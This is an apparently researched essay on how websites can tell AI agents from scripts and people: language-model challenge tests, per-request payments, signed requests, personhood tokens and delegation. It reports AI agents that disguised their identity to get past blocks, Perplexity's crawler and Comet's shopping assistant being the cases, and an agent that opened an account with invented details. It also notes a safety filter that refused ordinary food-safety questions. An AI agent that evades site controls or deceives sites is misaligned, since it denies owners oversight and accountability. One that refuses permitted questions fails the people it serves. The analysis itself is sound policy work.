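A program fills in one of 40 prepared reports with random names and values, then asks a question about them. For example, a report on drug tests gives figures for two receptors, 0.14 and 8.35, among dozens of other numbers, and the client has to say which receptor has the higher figure. The program computes the answer from its own copy of the values, without a model. Writing a test and checking the reply takes about a third of a millisecond in total, so the site avoids the expense of Kumar and colleagues' puzzles.

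Xu and Li gave 100 of these tests to eight language models, mostly small and fast ones. The models answered 772 of 800 questions correctly, or 96.5%, using 1,647 tokens on average. Individual models scored between 85% and 100% and typically took 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost two points because a safety filter stopped it from answering questions about food safety. Two simple text-processing scripts scored 21% and 4%.

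At 20 cents per million tokens, one test costs about 0.03 cents. That is more than proof of work costs at any difficulty websites commonly use, but less than the 0.05 cents a page is worth to the hypothetical crawler, so the test is not much use for throttling. Its value depends on whether it can keep scripts out. Xu and Li did not give these tests to people, but someone reading 250 words a minute would need more than three minutes to read a typical 820-word report.

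### Where the test could fail

The test works only if scripts do much worse than models. A score of 21% is high for a gate that allows retries, because a script with three attempts would get in about half the time. Requiring four correct answers out of five would admit 99% of clients that score 96.5% and less than 1% of scripts that score 21%. It would also use five times as many tokens, and a model that scored 85% would get in only 84% of the time. Both scripts were simple ones that the researchers wrote themselves, so the results don't show how well a determined programmer could do.

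The test also relies on the reports and questions staying secret. There are only 40 reports and 291 questions, and Xu and Li warn that somebody who collects enough tests could work out how they are built and answer them with fixed rules. They recommend replacing the collection regularly. The original definition of a CAPTCHA, however, required a test to hold up even when everybody can read its code.

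A third weakness, which would remain even if no script could pass, is that the test shows only that a model took part in one answer. A client can use a model for the test and then run a script until the pass expires, just as a person can solve a CAPTCHA and hand over to a program. Xu and Li suggest limiting each pass to certain operations and a number of uses, but frequent tests also cost honest agents more. The test doesn't show who sent the answer or why, so someone with harmful aims can use an agent throughout.

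Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents by their behaviour. Twelve people, three kinds of agent and several kinds of script made 720 visits to a test shop. Some of the scripts imitated people or agents. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on shopping tasks that were not in their training data, and the best labelled all 600 test visits correctly. None labelled a person's visit as software, but two of them labelled 46 and 47 of the 360 script visits as agents.

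The 24 human visits in the final test came from only four people, though none of them were in the training data. But the agents and scripts used the same software in training and testing, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise particular programs, and a new script could do better than these did. Xu and Li note that a script imitating an agent's behaviour could get a high score without using a model, and they call for a larger study.

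The proposal would combine both kinds of evidence into a score from 0 to 100. Passing a single test would give the full 100, so a script that guessed correctly would look as trustworthy as an agent with a verified identity.

### Asking for money instead

When an agent solves a puzzle, its operator spends money on computing, but the website earns nothing. A payment could cost the operator the same amount and give the site an income. The web has long had an HTTP status code for this, 402 "Payment Required", but sites have rarely used it.

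Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes one way to use the 402 code. A site owner sets a flat price per request, then decides for each crawler whether to let it in free, charge it or block it. A crawler that requests a page without offering to pay receives the 402 code and the price. It can then repeat the request and agree to the price. Crawlers can also include a maximum price in their first request. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site.

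The crawler must first register with Cloudflare and sign every request cryptographically. Otherwise anyone could pose as a well-known crawler and run up its bill. A crawler that hasn't set up payment gets the 402 code instead of the page, so it is effectively blocked.

A newer standard, x402, works without an account. Lohe, Ridgely and Papper, in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, explain the exchange:

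1. The client requests a page or service.
2. The server replies with the 402 code, the price, the currency it accepts and where to send the money.
3. The client pays and repeats the request with proof of payment.
4. A third party verifies the payment, and the server sends what the client asked for.

Agents usually pay in a stablecoin, a digital currency that tracks the dollar, because transfers cost a fraction of a cent and settle in under a second. The fees on older payment systems would exceed such a small charge. The seller doesn't need to know who the buyer is, though it can also require a signature.

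Prices start at a tenth of a cent per page, according to *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026). The table compares that price with the other gates in this section and with proof of work. Its figures are based on a new pass for every page and on token prices of 20 cents per million for Xu and Li's test and $2 per million for the word puzzles.

| Gate | Client pays for a million passes | Effect on the site's budget |
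|---|---|---|
| Proof of work, difficulty 5 | $1.39 | almost none |
| Xu and Li's test | about $330 | almost none |
| Payment of 0.1 cents a page | $1,000 | earns up to $1,000 |
| Hardest word puzzles | $92,000 | spends about $9,800 |

A price of 0.1 cents is twice what a page is worth to the hypothetical crawler, so it would keep that crawler out or make it much more selective. The reader's agent would readily pay it. A site can also raise its price at no cost to itself, and falling model prices don't weaken the charge.

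### Who pays so far

Paid crawling is still at an early stage. WotWP's *Can you charge AI bots for reading your site?* (2026) reports that pay per crawl was still in closed beta in December 2026, 17 months after Cloudflare announced it, and that nobody publishes what crawlers pay. Larger sums come from direct licensing deals, which Rijo says are worth up to $50 million a year and go mostly to the largest publishers.

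Payment over x402 has moved somewhat faster. Amazon's cloud business offered it to all customers of its content delivery network by July 2026, according to InfoQ (2026). Cloudflare's version entered a closed beta for American buyers and sellers on 30 September, and the company plans to open it widely by early 2027 (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*). The beta's first sellers include the financial site Stocktwits (Cloudflare, 2026, *Monetization Gateway beta*). In September, a site owner set a charge of one cent a page and watched Claude pay it (Mohanadasan, 2026, *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page*).

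x402 payments are hard to count because, on the public ledger where they settle, they look the same as other authorised transfers of the same currency. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) therefore treats its count as an upper bound. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) adds that one operator may control many of the paying wallets, so the number of wallets may overstate the number of customers.

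Estimates of what crawlers would pay are also uncertain. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) tests pricing methods by assuming that each crawler visit to a page is worth $0.004 to AI companies. That is four times the lowest price Rijo reports, but the visits were free, so the figure doesn't show that anyone would pay it.

### Deciding whom to charge

A site that charges for each request, unlike one that limits each client, doesn't have to work out which wallets belong together. A client that splits its requests among ten thousand wallets pays the same total as one that uses a single wallet.

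The site still has to decide which clients to charge. If it charges only crawlers, one that poses as an ordinary browser reads the page free unless another check catches it. Pay per crawl applies its prices after Cloudflare's bot-blocking rules have run, so it depends on those rules to find crawlers that don't identify themselves. The signature shows who is paying, but a crawler that wants to avoid paying won't sign.

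Tax law may also require sellers to know something about their buyers. InfoQ points out that European sellers who have to calculate value-added tax from the buyer's location can't do so when the payment is anonymous, and that x402 doesn't solve this problem.

A site could instead charge everyone who hasn't logged in, an option Lohe and colleagues plan to offer. The site then wouldn't have to tell people from software. But a person without an account who wanted to read one article would get the same bill as a crawler, and most people have no browser wallet to pay with.

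## Signed agents, proof of personhood and responsibility

After an incident like Skyvern's attempt to open an account with made-up details, a site's owner would want to know which company runs the software, who sent it, whether that person allowed it to open accounts, and whom to contact to stop it. Neither a solved puzzle nor a payment from an anonymous wallet reveals any of this.

Engineers and policy researchers have proposed other kinds of evidence. A cryptographic signature can show which operator an agent belongs to. Proof of personhood can show that a real person is behind a client, ideally without identifying them. A delegation token can record what that person allowed the agent to do.

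### How an agent signs its requests

Operators usually identify their agents by a name in the User-Agent header or by a published list of network addresses. But anyone can copy a name, and companies that rent cloud servers get addresses that others have used before. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes an alternative called Web Bot Auth, which an Internet Engineering Task Force working group is developing into a standard. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

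The method uses a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures, and the public key lets anybody check them but not make them.

1. The operator creates the two keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one, normally at a fixed place on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software signs a short text that includes the name of the site it is visiting, the web address of the published key, and the times when the signature begins and expires.
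3. The agent sends the signature and the key's web address along with the request.
4. The site fetches the public key from that address, keeps a copy for later requests, and checks the signature. A company that handles the site's traffic, such as Cloudflare, can do this on its behalf.
5. The site's owner decides whether to admit, limit, charge or block requests from that address.

The site and the operator need no prior agreement, and the site never holds a secret it could leak. Checking every signature takes some processor time, so a site can check one and then issue a pass for later requests. Meunier and Major warn that somebody could steal the pass, a weakness CAPTCHA tokens already have.

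### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the signer held a private key matching one published at the stated address. If the address belongs to OpenAI, the request came from somebody with OpenAI's key. Meunier and Major stress that this does not show whether the agent is harmless or has permission for what it is doing. Anyone can register a new domain and sign valid requests from it the same day. A client that a site has blocked can switch to another address, and Web Bot Auth is not designed to prevent this, because its purpose is to help honest operators whom sites want to recognise.

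A signature is therefore most useful once a site has some experience of the signer. The site could then ease its limits on operators with a good record, as Liu and Camp wanted to do for email senders. Like them, it would also have to decide how to treat newcomers.

Signatures can also leak. If the signed text names only the site, anyone who obtains the signature can use it for any page there until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An agent can prevent reuse on other pages by including the specific page in the signed text. An operator that loses control of its private key can only remove the public key from its website and wait for other sites to refresh their copies.

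The signature identifies the operator, not the user. Meunier and Major leave users and their permissions out of the design, and advise against giving each person a key because sites could use the keys to track people. A site that limits each signer has to guess how many people are behind each one, as it does with network addresses, because a million customers of one company look like a single client.

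The site also can't tell what kind of software sent the request, because an operator can sign a plain script's requests. Xu and Li point out that authenticating an agent's identity doesn't establish that a language model is taking part, just as a correct password doesn't establish that a person typed it.

A missing signature is even less informative. Most requests have none, and Meunier and Major say a site that sees none "has learned nothing about the sender". Suppose a site gets 100,000 visits a day, 1,000 of them from agents, and half of those agents sign. The 99,500 unsigned visits include 500 from agents, so an unsigned visitor has about a 0.5% chance of being an agent, compared with 1% for all visitors. The site still has to recognise those 500 by their technical traits or behaviour, with the kinds of errors found in the fingerprinting tests.

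### Who signs, and what happens to agents that declare themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, examined 30 widely used agents. It found no documentation that 21 of them disclose by default that they are AI. Six identified themselves to websites with browser names like Chrome's and connected from home or local IP addresses. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, though OpenAI's cloud browser now does too.

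Others have since joined or plan to. Cloudflare runs a programme for signed agents whose partners include Browserbase, which supplies cloud browsers to AI companies, and Block, whose open-source agent Goose runs on the user's own machine. Wang and colleagues report that bot-detection companies have begun to support the method. These examples don't show what share of agent traffic is signed. The working group published its first draft only in September 2026, and the details may still change.

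Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports the signatures but argues that Cloudflare's version suits crawlers better than agents and lets Cloudflare decide who gets in. The draft standard doesn't require sites to rely on Cloudflare, since any site can check a signature itself. But most of the many sites on Cloudflare's network will presumably accept its settings, so the objection has some force in practice.

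*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) measured how sites treat clients that give an AI agent's name without proof. The study's software fetched pages from 10,000 popular sites, first as Chrome, then under 15 other identities in random order, and then as Chrome again, all within a minute or two. In the main comparison, only the declared name changed. A client calling itself ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI uses when it fetches pages its users ask about, received the same page as Chrome from 74% of the sites and a different page from 5%, while 21% refused the request.

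Refusal rates depended on the name. Sites refused the AI names 18 to 28% of the time, an unknown research bot 5.7% of the time, and Firefox 0.5%. Chen and colleagues found that 88% of the refusals did not appear in the site's robots.txt file, where owners list the crawlers they want to keep out, so an operator could not have learned of them in advance.

Chen and colleagues conclude that honest self-identification has become a reason for sites to refuse a client. But their test clients misidentified themselves. A program at an Australian university that calls itself ChatGPT-User is an impostor, and site owners want impostors turned away. The researchers partly address this by having a genuine Anthropic fetcher, connecting from Anthropic's published addresses, request 326 pages. It received 77% of the pages that had been denied to their imitation of it.

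If that figure holds more widely, sites would refuse a verified agent about 4 to 6% of the time, which is 23% of the 18 to 28%. That is roughly the refusal rate for an unknown bot and about ten times the rate for Firefox. The fetcher proved its identity by address, so the result shows the value of verifiable identity in general, but sites may respond differently to signatures.

### Tokens from a device

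Signatures can't help a site that wants to know whether a person is there, such as one that runs a poll. The site needs evidence about the person, but identity documents reveal far more than it needs. Porcelli cites a study of US states that require age checks, in which one company served more than 60% of the sites that verify ages. The company often asked for a photograph of the visitor's face, an official identity document and the name of the site.

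Privacy Pass, a standard that Cloudflare and Apple already use, avoids this with blind signatures. The browser picks a random number and disguises it mathematically. An issuer signs the disguised number, and the browser removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The browser then gives the number and signature to a site as a token, which the site checks with the issuer's public key. The issuer can't tell whose token it was because it never saw the original number.

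On Apple devices, Apple confirms that the device is genuine before the issuer signs a token that lets the user skip the CAPTCHA. The token certifies only the device, so an agent running on its owner's laptop could presumably benefit from the same check, as could somebody who buys a hundred phones.

### Credentials for a person

In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which a trusted issuer would give to each eligible person at most once. The holder could prove to a site that they are a person without revealing which one. An attacker who can buy a hundred phones would still need a hundred people to get a hundred credentials from one issuer. As Porcelli notes, the proposal leaves open who the issuer would be, and nobody has deployed it in full.

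Several existing projects have chosen different issuers. World, a private company, verifies people by scanning their irises and counts about 18 million verified so far. Mozilla's PACT, announced in June 2026, relies on things that are hard to get in bulk, such as an account, a subscription or a phone number. Porcelli objects that these cost an attacker no more than they cost a user. The objection is strong for phone numbers, since passing Meta's phone check costs about 8 cents.

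Porcelli's own proposal, the Clear Human Web, relies on governments. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026, and to issue each person one unique set of identity data. The proposal would work like this:

1. Once per period, the user's wallet shows an issuer that it holds valid identity data, without disclosing a name or date of birth.
2. The issuer blindly signs a fixed number of tokens, which the browser stores.
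3. The browser spends one token each time it starts a session on a participating site. The site limits how long the session lasts and how fast the client can fetch pages.
4. Crawlers that the site wants, such as search engines, get in by signing their requests.

Anyone who publishes a participating site also has to prove that they are a person, so readers know that somebody is responsible for it. This proof doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

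### Sold and borrowed tokens

Porcelli lets a program act within its owner's allowance, so a site can't tell the program from its owner. Adler and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, because a holder can give a verified account to an AI agent. Proof of personhood therefore doesn't stop a browsing agent, and the site learns only that somebody vouched for the client.

The proposal is meant to limit volume instead. The most pages one person can fetch from a site with their tokens in a given period is the number of tokens times the pages allowed per minute times the minutes in a session. Someone who starts sessions on 20 sites a day needs 600 tokens a month. If a site allows ten pages a minute for an hour, each token covers 600 pages, and a program that uses all 600 tokens there can fetch 360,000 pages.

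Three people's tokens would therefore be enough to copy a million-page site in a month. At the 0.05 cents a page assumed for the crawler in the first section, the copy is worth $500, so the crawler's operator could pay each person more than $150. Each token would also work once at every other participating site that accepts its issuer, which makes the tokens more valuable. A site could shorten its sessions, but its readers would then run out of tokens sooner.

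In the version Porcelli calls the optimum, each person could appear only once per site in each period. With the same session limits, copying the site would then take 1,667 people. The wallets don't yet have the features this needs. Under current plans, a user can delete the pseudonym the issuer uses to count tokens and get a new one, so even the looser limit applies per pseudonym rather than per person.

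People do sell such credentials. Idena, an earlier project, verified people by having them all take a test at the same time. Porcelli cites a study by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman showing that by May 2022, 23 groups controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts. Most of the groups were run by organisers who at best paid participants for the use of their keys. Another study he cites describes a marketplace where AI agents offer people paid jobs, some involving credential fraud or getting past identity checks, for a median of $25. A CAPTCHA solution costs only 0.2 cents, so personhood credentials have an advantage over puzzles, though probably not enough to protect anything valuable.

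### Privacy, exclusion and the power of issuers

The blind signature protects readers' privacy fairly well. Sites that compare their records can't link two tokens to the same person, although they can still link visits by network address. An issuer that shares its records with a site could compare the time when a person collected tokens with the time of a visit. To prevent this, Porcelli proposes that browsers collect tokens well in advance. The token also identifies its issuer, so if each country has its own issuer, the site learns which country the reader's wallet comes from.

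The same protection also prevents anyone from dealing with misconduct. A site can see that a visitor is abusing it but cannot identify the visitor or keep them out for the rest of the period. The issuer recognises returning holders but never sees what they do. Porcelli acknowledges this gap and expects to close it only when a wallet can give each site its own lasting pseudonym for a person. Until then, the Clear Human Web offers no way to complain about an agent.

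Requiring an EU identity wallet would shut out anyone without one, including residents of other countries and people who don't own a suitable device. A site could offer them another way in, but unwanted clients would probably use it too.

Whoever issues the credentials also gains power over readers. If a government revokes someone's identity data, that person can't get new tokens, although the ones they already hold stay valid until the period ends. If the government also runs the issuer, it knows who has collected tokens, but not what they read. Whoever maintains the list of accepted issuers has to quickly remove any that sign tokens without checking applicants, because every site that trusts such an issuer will admit machines until it is removed.

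### What the user allowed

Neither a signed request nor a personhood token records what the agent is allowed to do. The table lists the kinds of evidence alongside what an owner might want to know.

| Evidence | Which operator | Which person it acts for | What that person allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved puzzle or anonymous payment | no | no | no |
| Signed request | yes, by web address | no | no |
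| Device token | no | no | no |
| Personhood token | no | only that somebody vouched for it | no |
| Delegation token | yes | yes, through an account | yes |

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, much as every aircraft has its own registration. Others could then look up details such as the instance's safety certificates, its past incidents, or whom to contact if it malfunctions and has to be shut down. This addresses the complaint problem more directly than any of the gates, provided that somebody maintains the records.

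*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one site with an account from another. The user signs in and issues a token that links them to a particular agent and specifies what the agent may do. For example, a traveller could allow an agent to buy one train ticket for up to $100 before Friday. The railway's site would check the token and refuse a second ticket, and the record would show who had authorised the first.

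*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests a simpler form, in which an agent adds a few lines to each ordinary web request to declare its identity, the user it represents and its purpose. One line would carry a delegation token tied to the user's existing account, so an agent could read a newspaper its user subscribes to without the newspaper learning the user's name. Sites that don't recognise the new lines would work as before.

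The part that identifies the operator has advanced furthest so far. Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign extra information, such as a statement of purpose, but Meunier and Major state that a signature expresses neither delegation nor consent. Operators and sites would have to agree on what the extra information means. Until they do, most agents will probably keep using their owner's login, which lets them do everything the owner can do on the site.

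### Cloudflare and Perplexity's crawlers

A dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity shows what can happen when agents don't identify themselves. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. Cloudflare's engineers had set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, and told all automated clients to stay out. When they asked Perplexity about the sites, it still gave detailed answers. According to Cloudflare, after Perplexity's declared crawlers were blocked, requests came from a client that posed as Chrome on a Mac and kept changing its IP address. Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to this client and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

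Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken Browserbase's traffic for its own, and that it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase. It also argued that software that fetches a page to answer a question a user has just asked is not a crawler, because it doesn't collect pages in bulk.

The first argument concerns the number of requests and doesn't explain how Perplexity could describe sites that had disallowed crawling. The second might, if one accepts that requests made for a user are exempt from rules written for crawlers. Signed requests could have helped settle how much of the traffic was Perplexity's. However, a signature made with Browserbase's key would have identified only Browserbase, so a company that supplies browsers to many others would need a separate key for each customer to identify them.

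### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

The other dispute concerns the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours.

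In October 2025 Amazon's lawyer sent Perplexity a letter accusing it of persistently refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued in November, and Perplexity called the legal threats "bullying" (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). Much of the argument was about the User-Agent name that Perplexity's browser, Comet, sent to websites. The name did not reveal when Comet's assistant was active, so Amazon could not use it to block the assistant.

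The lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). An appeals court paused the order about a week later.

On 4 August the appeals court cancelled it. Smith (2026), writing for three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, based the decision on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and fetches Amazon's pages. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission. The judges read "whoever" as a person or a company, and the assistant as a tool. They concluded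 that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, and that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity itself does.

Smith added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Its claims that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery were too abstract, and only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, which wasn't Amazon.

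MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September. The ruling concerns a temporary order, two laws and the evidence filed in one case, and Smith writes that it sets no general rules for AI agents. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. The ruling also depends on the browser running on the user's computer. A cloud agent's operator, by contrast, contacts the shop's servers directly, so a court might decide differently.

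The judges also left Amazon free to restrict access through its contract with customers. In March, the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* had suggested that sites write terms requiring agents to identify themselves. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has since turned to contract law. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began to block Muse, Meta's assistant, and to tell users that an unauthorised AI agent breaches the terms they agreed to. The next day it filed a new version of its complaint, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

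### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which operate openly and accept that a restaurant or airline may decline to take part. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and takes data from their accounts. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Whoever is right, a shop that doesn't know an agent is involved can't warn the customer, investigate a mistaken order or tell the agent's developer about a fault.

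Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. In court it compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details without Amazon's consent. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, so a rule that lets it refuse other companies' agents could protect Amazon from competition. A site can also show agents that identify themselves different content from what the user would see. Chen and colleagues found that content written only for agents is rare, but a user who receives only the agent's answer has no way to notice it.

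Comet doesn't closely resemble either a travel agency or Safari. A travel agency usually deals with the airline as a business, whereas Comet works inside the customer's own account, and Safari doesn't choose what to buy. The two sides are also arguing about separate things, because an agent's purchase can count as the user's own even if the agent has to identify itself. Somebody who signs a contract under a power of attorney, for example, binds the person they represent and normally states that they are signing for someone else.

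The need for disclosure also varies with what the agent does. When an agent buys something through its user's account, the shop already knows whom to hold responsible, so disclosure mainly helps sort out errors. When an agent opens new accounts or posts comments, the site may have nobody to hold responsible, and other people are harmed if it misbehaves. The case for requiring disclosure seems strongest there, and weakest for an agent that reads one public page for one person.

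Any such duty would mainly bind companies that have a reputation to protect. A person running an open-source agent on a laptop could ignore it, and the site would receive an ordinary unsigned request. Companies that complied would also be at a disadvantage as long as sites keep refusing even verified agents about ten times as often as they refuse Firefox.
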